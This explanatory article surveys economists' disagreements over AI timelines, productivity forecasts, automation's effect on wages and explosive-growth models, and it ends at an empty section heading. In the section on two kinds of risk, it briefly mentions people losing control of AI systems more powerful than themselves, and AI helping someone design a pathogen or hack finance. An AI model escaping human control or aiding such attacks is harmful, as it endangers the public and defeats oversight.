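# How Economists Disagree About AI Timelines and About the Priority of Labour-Market Risks

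## The questions that divide economists

The economics of artificial intelligence (AI) is the study of how increasingly capable software affects output, wages and employment, and of how governments should respond. Economists who work on it disagree by margins rare elsewhere in their discipline. Forecasts of the growth that AI will add over a decade, published since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, range from 0.1% to 30% a year, according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026). Even economists who agree on a growth figure may disagree on whether to worry most about lost jobs, catastrophe, or the harm governments could do by regulating too early.

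The debate about AI involves three separate questions: how fast its capabilities will advance, what capable AI will do to output and work, and which risks governments should address first. Public debate tends to treat these as a single dispute between believers in AI and sceptics. Computer scientists know most about capabilities, and economists know most about output and work. Priorities depend on both, and also on value judgements, such as how much a society should give up now to make an unlikely disaster less likely.

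### Capability and diffusion

An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of capability. The most discussed level is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here means AI that can do nearly all mental work at least as well as skilled humans. OpenAI's charter instead refers to most economically valuable work, and some forecasters require a system to match the best professionals at virtually every cognitive task. Two people who give different dates for AGI may therefore be forecasting different levels of capability. Transformative AI is defined by its effects. It means AI that changes the economy on the scale of the Industrial Revolution or more, however that comes about. A system could meet the definition of AGI for years before it had effects that large.

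During those years the technology spreads into actual use by firms and people, a process called diffusion. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, divides the process into stages. A capability first exists somewhere, probably inside the company that developed it. It then becomes part of widely used products and workflows, and only later measurably affects productivity, labour markets or national security. Computer scientists usually forecast the arrival of the capability, while economists usually forecast the change in the economy. A researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 could therefore both be right.

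Electricity is the standard example of a long lag. American manufacturing as a whole didn't become more productive until two to four decades after factories began to adopt electric power. *Why no one can agree on what AI will do to jobs*, from the AI news site Transformer, recounts that businesses first had to redesign their buildings and ways of working. Whether AI will take as long is open to dispute. Software reaches customers over the internet almost at once, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch. Sarma and colleagues add that sufficiently capable systems might speed up their own deployment. The user count is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because reorganising a hospital around a chatbot would take more than a year, far longer than it takes a person to start using one.

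### Output, tasks and the labour share

When economists ask what AI will do to the economy, they often mean what it will do to total factor productivity (TFP). TFP is output per combined unit of labour and capital, and it is the usual measure of technological progress. If a bakery makes 3% more loaves than last year with the same bakers and ovens, its TFP has risen by 3%. If it makes more only because it bought another oven, the extra loaves count towards gross domestic product (GDP) but may add nothing to TFP. A boom in data-centre construction can therefore raise GDP well before AI has made anybody more productive.

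Small differences in growth rates matter a great deal over time. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026) begins with the fact that American income per person has grown at roughly 2% a year for 150 years. An economy doubles in 35 years at 2%, in 28 at 2.5%, and in under three at 30%, a common threshold for what economists call explosive growth. Economists also distinguish a lasting rise in the growth rate from a one-time rise in the level of output, after which growth returns to its old pace. By most accounts, major past technologies such as electricity and computers raised the level. Much of the argument over explosive growth is about whether AI could bring a lasting rise in the growth rate by automating research, so that new ideas no longer depended on the supply of human researchers.

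The task-based model is the main tool for studying the effect on workers. It treats production as many tasks, each done by people or machines, and derives a technology's effect from which tasks move between them. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, gave the model a widely used form. In their version, technology lowers the demand for labour by moving tasks from people to machines (the displacement effect) and raises it by creating new tasks in which people have the advantage (the reinstatement effect).

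The two effects show up in the labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers rather than to owners of capital. Take a firm that adds $100 million of value a year and pays $60 million of it in wages, a labour share of 60%. If machines take over tasks for which it paid $10 million in wages, and nothing else changes, the share falls to 50%. But if cheaper production also lets the firm expand until it adds $130 million of value, and the share stays at 50%, it pays $65 million in wages, more than before automation. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's framework, automation always lowers the labour share but can raise or lower the demand for labour, whereas new tasks raise both.

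In *The AI Labor Debate*, an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, Tawil (2026) illustrates displacement with a shop that replaces four cashiers with four automatic checkouts and one employee to watch them. Output per worker goes up, and three people need other work. On the reinstatement side, he reports that 60% of jobs in 2018 were in professions that did not exist in 1940. The two effects need not balance. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute the slower growth of American employment over the three decades before their paper to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, along with weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth.

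Most jobs are bundles of tasks, so it is hard to predict job losses from a list of what AI can do. Economists use the word exposure for the share of a job's tasks that AI could do or speed up, whether or not anyone uses it for them. Radiologists are the standard example. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton advised hospitals to stop training them, because software would soon read scans better. There are now more radiologists, and their pay is higher. In a May 2026 talk, Jones attributed this to radiologists' other tasks, which can become more valuable when a machine takes over part of the work. He expects wages to fall where AI takes over every task, and gives Uber drivers as an example.

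### Two kinds of risk

The question of priorities concerns two different kinds of danger. One is that AI will put many people out of work or lower their pay. The other is catastrophic risk, the risk of mass death or lasting collapse. Its extreme case is existential risk, which means human extinction or permanent ruin. Jones describes two routes to the extreme case. Somebody could use AI to design a virus deadlier than Ebola that spreads for months before symptoms appear, or people could lose control of AI systems more powerful than themselves.

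Forecasts of how much AI will raise unemployment differ widely, but anyone can check them against the unemployment rate that the American government publishes every month. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said in 2025 that AI could push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. Goldman Sachs, the investment bank, expects it to rise by about half a percentage point while workers adjust.

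Losses of this kind also tend to be gradual, and societies know how to insure against them. Unemployment benefit is the oldest form of this insurance. Wage insurance, which Tawil wants governments to design and pilot, makes up part of the difference when a displaced worker has to take a lower-paid job. A government can expand such schemes after the losses begin, though the delay hurts those who lose out in the meantime. However, wages in hand-weaving fell sharply once the mechanised loom spread in the nineteenth century, and retraining programmes have a poor record. Insurance also depends on most people, or at least most of the tax base, still being able to pay in, which is less certain if AI takes over most work within a few years.

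Extinction, by contrast, has no precedent from which to estimate a probability, it leaves nobody to compensate, and no later government can correct the mistake. Jones wrote that the question of how much to spend on preventing it "at first struck me as too open-ended" for standard economics, as quoted in the newspaper DT Next. Economists have one familiar tool, the value of a statistical life, which is the sum that a society will spend to prevent one expected death, about $10 million in American policy. They can use it to put a price on the harm, but they must still rely on judgement to estimate how likely the harm is.

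The two dangers also differ in timing. A company has to adopt AI before it can lay anyone off because of it, so slow diffusion gives workers and governments time to adjust. A terrorist who wants help with a pathogen needs only one working system. For this reason, Sarma and colleagues advise governments to tie safety measures to what AI can do, and say that labour and education policy can follow AI's observed effects on the economy. Confidence that diffusion will be slow is a good reason to worry less about jobs, but a much weaker one to worry less about misuse.

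### Where the camps cross

The views of five prominent economists show that the three questions are separate, because those who expect more from AI do not always fear it more.

- Daron Acemoglu of MIT, who won the Nobel prize in 2024, expects AI to add less than 1% to American productivity over ten years, yet Acemoglu (2025), in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, predicts a wider gap between the incomes of capital and labour, and he regards the pursuit of AGI as an agenda for displacing people from meaningful work.
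- Charles Jones of Stanford, a leading theorist of economic growth, stresses the bottlenecks that will delay the gains from AI, while Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, finds that spending 5% of GDP a year against catastrophe could be justified.
- Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia, on leave at Anthropic, thinks that AI "may give us only a few years" to adapt, as he put it in Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), and that displaced workers may find no other work to move into, because machines will learn the new jobs too.
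- Tyler Cowen of George Mason University wrote "I think it is AGI, seriously" about OpenAI's o3 model in Marginal Revolution's *o3 and AGI, is April 16th AGI day?* (2025), but guesses that AI will raise growth by only half a percentage point a year.
- John Cochrane of Stanford's Hoover Institution hopes that AI will be one of the defining technologies of the age, as the steam engine was in the 1830s, and argues in Cato Institute's *AI Must We Act Now* that governments should deal with problems as they appear and leave the technology unsteered until then.

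Acemoglu and Cowen both forecast modest growth, but for largely different reasons. Acemoglu doubts that AI will do much of the work that makes up most of the economy, such as nursing, teaching and the skilled trades. In *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* (2025), Cowen points to regulators, reluctant colleagues and sectors such as universities that are slow to adopt anything new, and says that pessimism about AI models plays no part in his view. They also disagree about workers. Cowen expects AI to change jobs and social status radically without causing mass unemployment, according to a description of one of his talks in New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026).

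Jones shares much of Cowen's reasoning about bottlenecks but also uses it to explain why AI could be dangerous. If production is a chain that depends on its weakest link, strengthening most of the links helps only a little, so the benefits of AI come slowly. But breaking a single link can do great damage. Jones gives the example of an AI with superhuman programming skills that helps a criminal hack the financial system or a virology laboratory. An economist who accepts this view of production can therefore expect AI to raise growth slowly and still treat the risk of catastrophe as urgent.

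The answers to these questions partly depend on one another. An economist who believed that AI would never improve on today's systems would have little reason to support spending 5% of GDP on preventing extinction, and one who expected machines to perform every human task by 2030 could hardly expect the labour market to stay undisturbed. Between those extremes, almost any combination of answers is consistent, and most have defenders.

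### How the debate developed

Growth theorists began studying AI in earnest in the late 2010s. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones published *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* in 2019, the same year Acemoglu and Restrepo set out their account of displaced and new tasks. This early work was largely about mechanisms, but ChatGPT created demand for numerical estimates. Goldman Sachs and the consultancy McKinsey issued large ones in 2023. In 2024 Acemoglu produced a far smaller one, and Korinek and Donghyun Suh published a set of scenarios in which annual growth reached 18%. AI Frontiers describes the gap between these two as 25-fold, but Acemoglu's 0.71% is a total for ten years and the 18% is a rate for a single year, so the annual ratio is nearer 250. Korinek and Suh's forecast also holds only if a stated scenario comes true, whereas Acemoglu was estimating what he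 thought would happen.

Catastrophe entered the mainstream literature at about the same time. Jones published *The A.I. Dilemma*, on the trade-off between growth and existential risk, in 2024. His paper on how much to spend on reducing that risk followed in 2025 and became a chapter in a volume on transformative AI from the National Bureau of Economic Research, the main American network of academic economists. By 2026 the alarm had spread well beyond specialists. In July more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including sixteen Nobel laureates, signed a call to prepare for a transformation that could be larger than the Industrial Revolution. Acemoglu, Korinek and Cowen were among the signatories. Cochrane's response began "You must be kidding," as Axios' *Top economists' AI warning* (2026) reported two days after the call.

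## The case for small effects over the next decade

Most of the case for small effects follows from the fact that a technology can save an economy no more than the cost of the work it takes over. AI can draft a press release in seconds, but press releases make up a tiny part of what an economy produces, and firms must still find it worthwhile to buy the software and reorganise their work. Acemoglu used this reasoning to produce the best-known low estimate. Some economists have used his formula with different inputs and reached estimates ten times as high.

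### Acemoglu's sum

The formula comes from Hulten's theorem, which the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. In a competitive economy, a small improvement in one activity raises total productivity by the size of the improvement times that activity's share of GDP. If hairdressing makes up 1% of GDP and becomes 10% cheaper to provide, TFP rises by 0.1%. Prices will shift and some hairdressers may change trades, but the theorem ignores these knock-on effects. An efficient economy already has its workers and machines where they add most, so moving a few of them gains almost nothing. Acemoglu applies the theorem to tasks:

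TFP gain over ten years = share of GDP in tasks that AI affects × average cost saving in those tasks

Acemoglu takes two steps to estimate the share of GDP that AI will affect. He starts with work by Eloundou and colleagues, who had GPT-4 rate more than 19,000 work tasks by how much of each AI could do, allowing for software that developers might later build on top of existing models. He keeps only the tasks of which AI could do more than half and weights occupations by their wage bills, which leaves 20% of the economy exposed. He then estimates how much of that firms could profitably automate. Svanberg and colleagues had put the figure at 23% for exposed tasks in computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images, and Acemoglu applies it to all exposed tasks. He therefore expects AI to affect 4.6% of the economy (23% of 20%) within ten years.

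For the cost saving, he averages two experiments. In Noy and Zhang's, professionals finished short writing tasks 40% faster with ChatGPT. In Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond's, customer service staff at one company resolved problems about 14% faster with an AI assistant. The average is 27%, but it applies only to labour, which accounts for 53.5% of costs in the exposed industries, so total costs fall by 14.4%. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a TFP gain of 0.66% over the decade, or a little over 0.06 percentage points a year.

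The April 2024 working paper gave a figure of 0.71%, which still circulates. In that version, Acemoglu put labour's share of costs at 57%. The journal version uses a lower share, which accounts for the difference.

Acemoglu regards even 0.66% as an upper bound, because the experiments covered tasks that are easy for AI to learn, where success is simple to measure and depends on few circumstances. He assumes that about a quarter of exposed tasks are harder and that AI saves only a quarter as much on them, which lowers the total to 0.53%. GDP would rise more than TFP, perhaps by 1% to 1.5%, because firms would also invest in new equipment. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse* that in June 2026 he still held to about 0.55% for TFP and about 5% of tasks.

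### Which assumption moves the answer

Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, used the same formula with inputs based on their own reading of the evidence and got 0.68 points a year, nearly ten times Acemoglu's result. The last column below starts from the working paper's figures and changes one input at a time.

| Input | Acemoglu (working paper) | Aghion and Bunel | Annual TFP gain if only this input changes |
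|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy exposed to AI | 20% | 60% | 0.21 points |
| Share of that which is profitable to automate | 23% | 50% | 0.15 points |
| Saving in labour costs | 27% | 40% | 0.10 points |
| Labour's share of costs | 57% | 57% | 0.07 points (no change) |
| All inputs together | 0.07 points | 0.68 points | |

Exposure matters most, and it is Aghion and Bunel's weakest assumption. Their 60% figure comes from Pizzinelli and colleagues, who looked at the abilities that occupations require rather than the tasks they involve. Aghion and Bunel acknowledge that it isn't a share of GDP, but they expect the GDP share to be similar. The 40% saving comes from experiments on selected tasks. Multiplying the 60% by the 40% assumes that AI speeds up all of a manager's work about as much as it speeds up drafting a memo.

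Estimates of exposure vary even when economists use the same data. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) also draws on Eloundou and colleagues, but counts a job as exposed if AI could automate at least half of its activities. By that definition, 42% of jobs are exposed, twice Acemoglu's share.

Aghion and Bunel have a better case on profitability. The 23% reflects what computer vision cost at the time of the study, so using it for a whole decade assumes AI will get no cheaper. Computing costs have recently fallen by about 22% a year. At that pace, half of the exposed tasks would be worth automating within ten years. If costs fell by 50% a year, about 80% would be.

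Acemoglu replies that chips are only one part of the cost, alongside programming and data, and that cheaper chips bring diminishing returns. He considers even a 10% annual fall in the cost of vision tasks aggressive, and such a fall would raise his total only to about 0.9% over the decade. Both sides extrapolate from software that recognises images to software that writes, which Acemoglu calls "not an innocuous" step. A language model that can do many jobs without modification probably costs less to set up than a vision system built for one job, which favours the higher figure.

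The OECD's estimates fall in between. *Miracle or Myth?* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2024) puts the American gain at 0.25 to 0.6 points of TFP a year. In the cautious scenario from their 2025 slides, 23% of firms use AI after ten years, the same percentage that Acemoglu uses for profitable tasks. That scenario still produces about four times his result. One reason is that the three economists treat a 30% gain on a task as a saving on all costs. They reason that when a programmer finishes early, the computer and the office are also free for other work. They also count the benefit to firms whose suppliers become cheaper.

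Their later figures are higher. In *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies*, Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025) projected that AI would add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity (output per worker or per hour) in the United States and Britain. The top of the range assumes that AI spreads as fast as mobile phones and reaches about 60% of firms by 2034. Italy and Japan, which have less finance and software and more manufacturing, would gain 0.2 to 0.8 points. In *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Filippucci, Gal and Schief raised their upper estimate for American TFP to 0.9 points.

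Penn Wharton's forecast is closer to Acemoglu's. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025), which compares fourteen forecasts, summarises it as a 1.5% gain in productivity and GDP by 2035, with the contribution peaking at 0.2 percentage points in 2032. Penn Wharton also puts the share of exposed work that firms profitably automate at only 23%. At the high end, Anthropic estimated 0.7 to 1.8 percentage points a year from records of how people use its Claude models (*AI Economics*, 2026). That estimate may be too high, because Anthropic sells Claude and the people who use it for a task are probably those it helps most.

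Most of these forecasts are small only compared with talk of explosive growth. Labour productivity in the G7 countries grew by 0.6% a year between 2014 and 2023, according to OECD figures in Conversable Economist's *AI and Future Growth* (2026), so an extra 0.6 points would double that rate. Computers and the internet added 1 to 1.5 points to annual American labour productivity growth during the 1990s boom. Under the OECD's most favourable assumptions, AI would have about as large an effect.

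### What the estimates leave out

Critics usually complain that all these forecasts measure the AI of a few years ago, and they are largely right. Filippucci, Gal and Schief's *Supplemental Appendix to "Aggregate Productivity Gains from AI"* lists the seven experiments behind their 30% estimate of task-level gains, all of which used tools from 2020 to 2023. They call the estimate conservative, partly because stronger models may bring larger gains.

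They also correct an error in earlier work, in which economists treated the percentage of time saved as the percentage rise in output. A worker who needs 40% less time per task can complete 67% more tasks in an hour. The correction raises the average gain across the seven experiments from 37% to 57%.

Better performance on the same tasks would have a limited effect on Acemoglu's estimate. If AI did all of the affected tasks at no cost, the cost saving would rise from 14.4% to 100%, but the gain would still be only 4.6% over ten years, or less than half a percentage point a year. For a much larger gain, AI would have to take on more of the economy's tasks.

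Work on earlier automation suggests that savings move towards that ceiling over time. Jones and Tonetti find that a firm typically switches from a worker to a machine when the two cost the same, so the switch itself adds nothing to productivity. Productivity rises afterwards because machines keep improving, while people's performance at the task hardly changes. They estimate that machines improve faster than people by at least five percentage points a year. Acemoglu's calculation holds the saving fixed, so it omits this effect.

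A larger omission is AI's effect on research. If AI helps scientists find new drugs and materials, productivity could keep rising after firms have automated everything they profitably can. Acemoglu excludes this because he thinks large advances of this kind are unlikely within ten years. Cowen objected in 2024 that Acemoglu's conclusion therefore just reflects his assumptions. If much of the benefit came in years 10 to 15, a ten-year forecast could be correct but still mislead readers about AI's longer-term effects.

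Aghion and Bunel also leave out research, and say their estimate may be a lower bound for that reason. They are cautious about how soon gains from research would arrive, because somebody still has to make and test each of the millions of materials that an AI system proposes. They say their estimate could also be too high, because the few large companies that control the data and computing power AI needs could keep out new firms that would make better use of AI.

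Acemoglu accepts that AI could create new tasks, which could raise productivity more than automation does. He leaves these tasks out of his main estimate, partly because some would be harmful. Manipulative advertising and cyberattacks, for example, create paid work for the people who carry them out and the people who defend against them. In a calculation he calls very speculative, AI raises measured GDP by 2% but leaves people 0.72% worse off.

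His forecast also depends on how capable AI becomes. He told Lichtenberg that for really large gains from automation, "we really, really need something close to AGI," and he doubts that it is near, because current models do badly at too many parts of real work. Someone who expects AGI within the decade would have to replace both his inputs and his formula, which relies on Hulten's theorem and is accurate only for small changes. The case for small effects would then rest on how slowly firms adopt technology and on the work that remains hard to improve.

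### Slow diffusion

Aghion and Bunel put electricity's lag at about thirty years and attribute it to the layout of machines. Steam-powered factories ran all their machines from one central shaft, so machines of the same kind had to stand side by side. Owners who bought electric power at first used it to turn the same shaft. They could arrange machines in the order of the work only in the 1910s, once motors were small enough for each machine to have its own, and that led to the assembly line. Computers were also slow to raise productivity. Acemoglu cites a study by Greenwood and Yorukoglu, who predicted that firms would spend at least twenty years adjusting to digital technology before productivity took off.

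It is hard to say when the thirty-year delay in this argument begins. If it began with the launch of ChatGPT, it would end in 2052. But Aghion and Bunel count from the 1990s, when machine learning, in which software learns from data instead of following written rules, became prominent, so on their count the delay is nearly over. AI would then add 0.8 percentage points a year to productivity growth if it matched the effect of computers in America in the late 1990s, and 1.3 points if it matched that of electricity in Europe in the 1920s. They expect the effect to fade once the whole economy has adopted AI.

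Cowen thinks so highly of the models that his guess of half a point a year relies on slow adoption more than any other prominent forecast does. His guess is also hard to check, because half a point in one year's figures looks much like an ordinary fluctuation.

By 2026 AI had spread faster than electricity but had not yet changed most firms much. A quarter of American businesses use it, according to Census Bureau survey figures that Fortune reported in December 2026, and more than 60% of computing and publishing firms do. In the OECD economists' cautious scenario, 23% of firms use AI after ten years, and businesses passed that mark about four years after ChatGPT appeared. The comparison somewhat overstates AI's progress, because the 23% refers to firms that use AI across all their exposed tasks, and a business can report using AI in a survey long before it reaches that point.

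AI has been slower to affect profits. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, no more than in its previous survey. This roughly fits the history of electricity, when factories that bought electric motors gained little until they rearranged their machines. Firms have likewise adopted AI without reorganising their work.

National productivity figures give some support to the case for larger effects. *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that American labour productivity grew by 1.3% a year from 2013 to 2019 and has grown by 2.4% a year since 2022. CSIS considers the data too limited to attribute the faster growth to AI. The economist Alex Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* (2026), at first saw no sign of AI in the aggregate numbers,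 but changed his mind in March 2026 after a large upward revision.

If AI caused even a tenth of the acceleration, its contribution would be 0.11 points a year, which is more than Acemoglu's forecast. The comparison is loose because labour productivity also rises when firms buy more equipment, while TFP does not. The figures are evidence against the very lowest estimates, but only weak evidence against an estimate of half a point.

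### Bottlenecks

Even if a firm adopts AI immediately, some of its work will go no faster. Jones quantifies this with a weak-links model, whose key parameter is the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily one task can replace another. He sets it at one half, which means that tasks are poor substitutes for each other.

With an elasticity of one half, the model works like a car journey. If a driver could instantly cover a stretch that normally takes 2% of the travel time, the trip would take only 2% less time. Similarly, if a share *s* of the economy becomes infinitely productive and nothing else changes, output rises to 1/(1 − *s*) times its old level, a gain of about 2% when *s* = 2%. If the people who did the automated work move to other tasks, the gain is still only about 4%.

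Computers offer a partial precedent for AI. According to Filippucci, Gal and Schief's slides, TFP in American computer and electronics manufacturing rose by around 800% between 1995 and 2007, while the industry's share of the economy fell from 2.2% to 1.7%. As its products became cheaper, customers spent a smaller share of their money on them, so the industry's later improvements added less to productivity growth across the economy. Economists call this Baumol's growth disease, after William Baumol. Filippucci and colleagues expect it to limit the gains from AI if those gains stay concentrated in fields such as finance and software, because demand for any one service, such as legal advice, is limited.

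But the same figures suggest that Jones's elasticity may be too pessimistic. In a simplified model that Filippucci and colleagues set out, where workers can change industries freely, an elasticity of one half would have cut the industry's share of the economy by about two-thirds. The share actually fell by less than a quarter, perhaps because people kept finding new uses for cheap computers. Evidence from one industry can't establish the value for the whole economy, and tasks within a firm may be harder to substitute for one another than products in a shop. Acemoglu also uses one half for tasks, based on an estimate by Humlum.

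Software development offers a more recent test. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, in a study that MIT Sloan described in September 2026, found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but the number of software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match. People still have to decide what to build, check that it works and persuade others to use it. In Jones's formula, a 180% rise in coding would produce a 30% rise in releases if coding made up a little over a third of the work. Slow adjustment could also explain part of the gap, in which case releases will catch up as software companies reorganise. The study is good evidence that a large gain in one task leads to a smaller gain in what reaches customers, but weaker evidence that this will always be the case.

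Bottlenecks limit growth much less as AI takes over more of the economy. By the same formula, output doubles if half of the economy becomes infinitely productive and rises tenfold if 90% does. This is a problem for anyone who, like Cowen, believes that AGI has arrived or is close but still expects it to add half a percentage point to growth. In Cunningham's comparison, the two forecasts in which machines take over most or all tasks within about twenty years are for extra growth of 18% and 30% a year, while none of the other twelve exceeds 3%.

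A rough calculation shows how slow adoption would have to be for AI to add only half a percentage point a year to growth. Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, whose 2023 forecast Cunningham includes, put mental work at about 60% of the American economy. Assume AI doubled the productivity of that work, which is far less than AGI would make possible, and physical work did not improve. With Jones's elasticity of one half, output would eventually rise by 43%. At half a point a year, that would take about seventy years. The regulators, reluctant colleagues and universities that Cowen cites would have to slow adoption for most of a century, unless much of the benefit took forms that GDP does not count, such as free services.

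## The case for rapid economic transformation

Economists who expect AI to transform the economy accept most of the arithmetic behind the low forecasts, but they reject the premise that people will go on doing a large part of the work for decades. If machines could do all the work, a shortage of workers would no longer hold growth back, and growth in standard models would reach 10%, 20% or more a year. The main evidence against this view comes from the bond market, where long-term interest rates are much lower than simple theory predicts they would be if investors expected such growth.

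### Machines as labour

Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, divides economic history by which input was scarce. Before the Industrial Revolution it was land, and populations grew until wages were barely enough to live on. Since then it has been labour. Firms can build as many machines as people will save for, but they can't build workers, and pay has risen about twentyfold. AGI, together with robots for physical work, would end that scarcity. Korinek writes output in such an economy as

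Y = A × F(K, L + M)

where A is technology, K is ordinary capital, L is human labour and M is machines that can do anything a worker can. M and L simply add up, so a firm gains as much from one more machine as from one more worker.

Machines that work without human help create a feedback loop. They produce output, their owners invest part of it in more machines, and those produce more output. Today the same investment runs into diminishing returns, because a second laptop does little for an accountant who already has one. Suppose that every $100 of these self-sufficient machines produces $50 of output a year, that $10 of the machines wears out, and that owners reinvest $28. The stock of machines then grows by 18% a year, and so does output. If engineers also keep improving the machines, the growth rate rises each year. The share of output paid as wages, known as the labour share, falls towards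 zero.

Limited supplies of minerals, land and energy could slow the loop. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a survey of growth models, Trammell and Korinek (2023) doubt that this will happen soon, because natural resources account for less than 5% of income and sunlight delivers energy to the Earth more than 5,000 times as fast as people use it. In a model where resources keep a fixed 5% share of income, full automation raises capital's share from 33% to 95%. If technology improves by 1% a year, long-run growth would then rise from 1.5% to 20% a year. But if resources are harder to replace than this model assumes, growth eventually stops.

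### AI that does research

AI could also speed up growth by doing research, though the models' predictions are less certain here. New ideas get harder to find as a field advances, so research effort has to keep rising to maintain the pace of progress. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate by Bloom and colleagues that if the number of researchers grows by 1% a year, technology improves by about a third of a percent a year.

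At that rate, a feedback loop through research alone would die out. Doubling the world's research effort would eventually improve technology by 26%. If machines did the research, an economy made 26% richer could pay for 26% more of them, which would improve technology by a further 8%. The next round would add less than 3%. The gains grow from round to round only if the ratio is above one, meaning that a 1% rise in effort improves technology by more than 1%.

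Some of the fields that matter most to AI may pass that test. Chips improved about five times as fast as their research workforce grew, which suggests a ratio near 5, provided the industry didn't benefit much from research elsewhere. Eth and Davidson put the ratio for AI software above one. Research effort could also rise very quickly. Trammell and Korinek calculate that the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world, if AI software were as efficient as the brain. That capacity has doubled about every ten months for six years. At the same pace, it would reach 640 million virtual researchers after five more years.

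Partial automation could be enough for explosive growth if both loops operate at once. In Aghion, Jones and Jones's 2019 model, using Bloom's estimate, growth becomes explosive when machines' share of research is more than three times people's share of production. People account for around 60% of production today, so automating all of research would not be enough. If their share fell to 20%, machines would need to do just over 60% of research. This version of the model assumes an elasticity of substitution of one, which is more optimistic than the one half that Jones uses in his work on bottlenecks.

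Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, extend the condition to an economy with many research sectors, where progress in one speeds up progress in others. Better software speeds up chip design, for instance, and a richer economy pays for more of both. Growth explodes if these effects together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas. In a simple simulation based on recent AI trends, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere produce a singularity within six years, meaning that the model's growth rate goes to infinity. No real economy could grow infinitely fast, so the result is best read as a sign that growth would speed up until something outside the model stopped it. Bottlenecks do not prevent the explosion as long as automation keeps advancing fast enough.

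The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that vastly more researchers would be useful. Epoch AI, a research organisation studying AI trends, points out that extra researchers help only if they can divide the work, do the parts in parallel and combine the results. In standard models, this never becomes harder as the number of researchers grows. Epoch AI still expects automated research to produce a technological explosion, but thinks the usual evidence for one is weaker than it looks.

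Trammell and Korinek set out the extreme case, in which some experiments can't begin until others finish and growth can never exceed a fixed rate. Historical data can't rule this out, because they show only how fast ideas get harder to find relative to how well research can be done in parallel, not either one separately. AI research may also depend on information that only real economic activity generates, such as what employees learn on the job, in which case even a million AI researchers as able as Einstein would have to wait for the rest of the economy to produce it.

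### Korinek and Suh's scenarios

The 18% growth rate cited in many comparisons comes from *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024). Korinek and Suh divide work into much smaller tasks than official job descriptions do, such as recalling a theory or reading a student's expression, and rank them by how much computing power a machine needs to do them. Adding up a spreadsheet column needs little, while walking over rough ground needs a great deal. As computers improve, machines steadily become able to do more demanding tasks.

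Korinek and Suh treat new jobs as new combinations of old tasks, so new jobs don't change their analysis. A prompt engineer, for example, decides on a goal, writes instructions, and reads and judges the result, all of which people did long before chatbots. The future of work therefore depends on whether human tasks have a maximum complexity. If they do, machines eventually reach it, but if some tasks are always too hard for machines, people may always have work.

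They simulate four cases:

- In business as usual, machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year, and output and wages both grow by about 2% a year, much as they have for a century.
- In the baseline AGI scenario, machines can do everything within 20 years. Wages rise a little, then collapse before automation is complete, and growth settles at 18% a year.
- In the aggressive AGI scenario, full automation takes five years and wages collapse after about three.
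- In the fourth scenario, machines quickly take over a large share of tasks but a long tail of hard ones remains. Wages collapse, then start to recover around the ninth year, once enough capital has built up to make workers scarce again.

Wages rise at first because people move to the tasks that machines can't do, where they have more machines to support them. Wages fall when automation spreads faster than firms can build machines. There are then too few machines to do every task that could be automated, so some people keep doing those tasks and earn only what a machine would. With Korinek and Suh's starting amount of capital, this happens when machines can do 82% of tasks. Under their parameters, the wage drops to a little over a third of its starting level and stays there while output grows rapidly.

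The 18% depends on assumptions that have nothing to do with AI. In the earlier example, which uses their figures, the owners of $100 of machines reinvest $28, or 56% of output. The world now invests roughly a quarter of its output. At that rate, their fully automated economy would grow by only 2.5% a year. People would probably save more if machines earned such high returns, and owners of capital already save more of their income than workers do. But it is far from safe to assume that households would save more than half of everything the economy produces.

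Faster automation isn't always worse for workers. Korinek and Suh prove a result for the case in which some tasks always remain unautomated, and the table applies it using the parameters from their simulations.

| Share of remaining tasks automated each year | Long-run wage growth |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2% a year |
| 5% | 10% a year |
| 9% | 18% a year |
| 15% | 6% a year |
| More than 18% | Wages collapse and stay low |

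Faster automation raises wages more quickly up to a rate of 9%, because investment keeps up. Above that rate, the limited supply of machines holds wages back. The exact thresholds depend on the same saving behaviour as the 18% growth rate, so an economy that invested less would reach the dangerous range at a lower rate of automation.

The outcome for workers also depends on other assumptions. If minerals account for a fixed 10% of income, wages peak after about ten years even in the business-as-usual scenario. If society reserves some jobs for people that machines could do, such as those of priests and judges, wages may keep rising. Trammell and Korinek add that past data can't establish how low wages would fall after full automation, because versions of the model that fit the data equally well imply different levels. The prediction that wages rise at first is firmer, and it means that healthy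 wage growth in the early years would not show that workers were safe from a later fall.

### Restrepo's economy without essential workers

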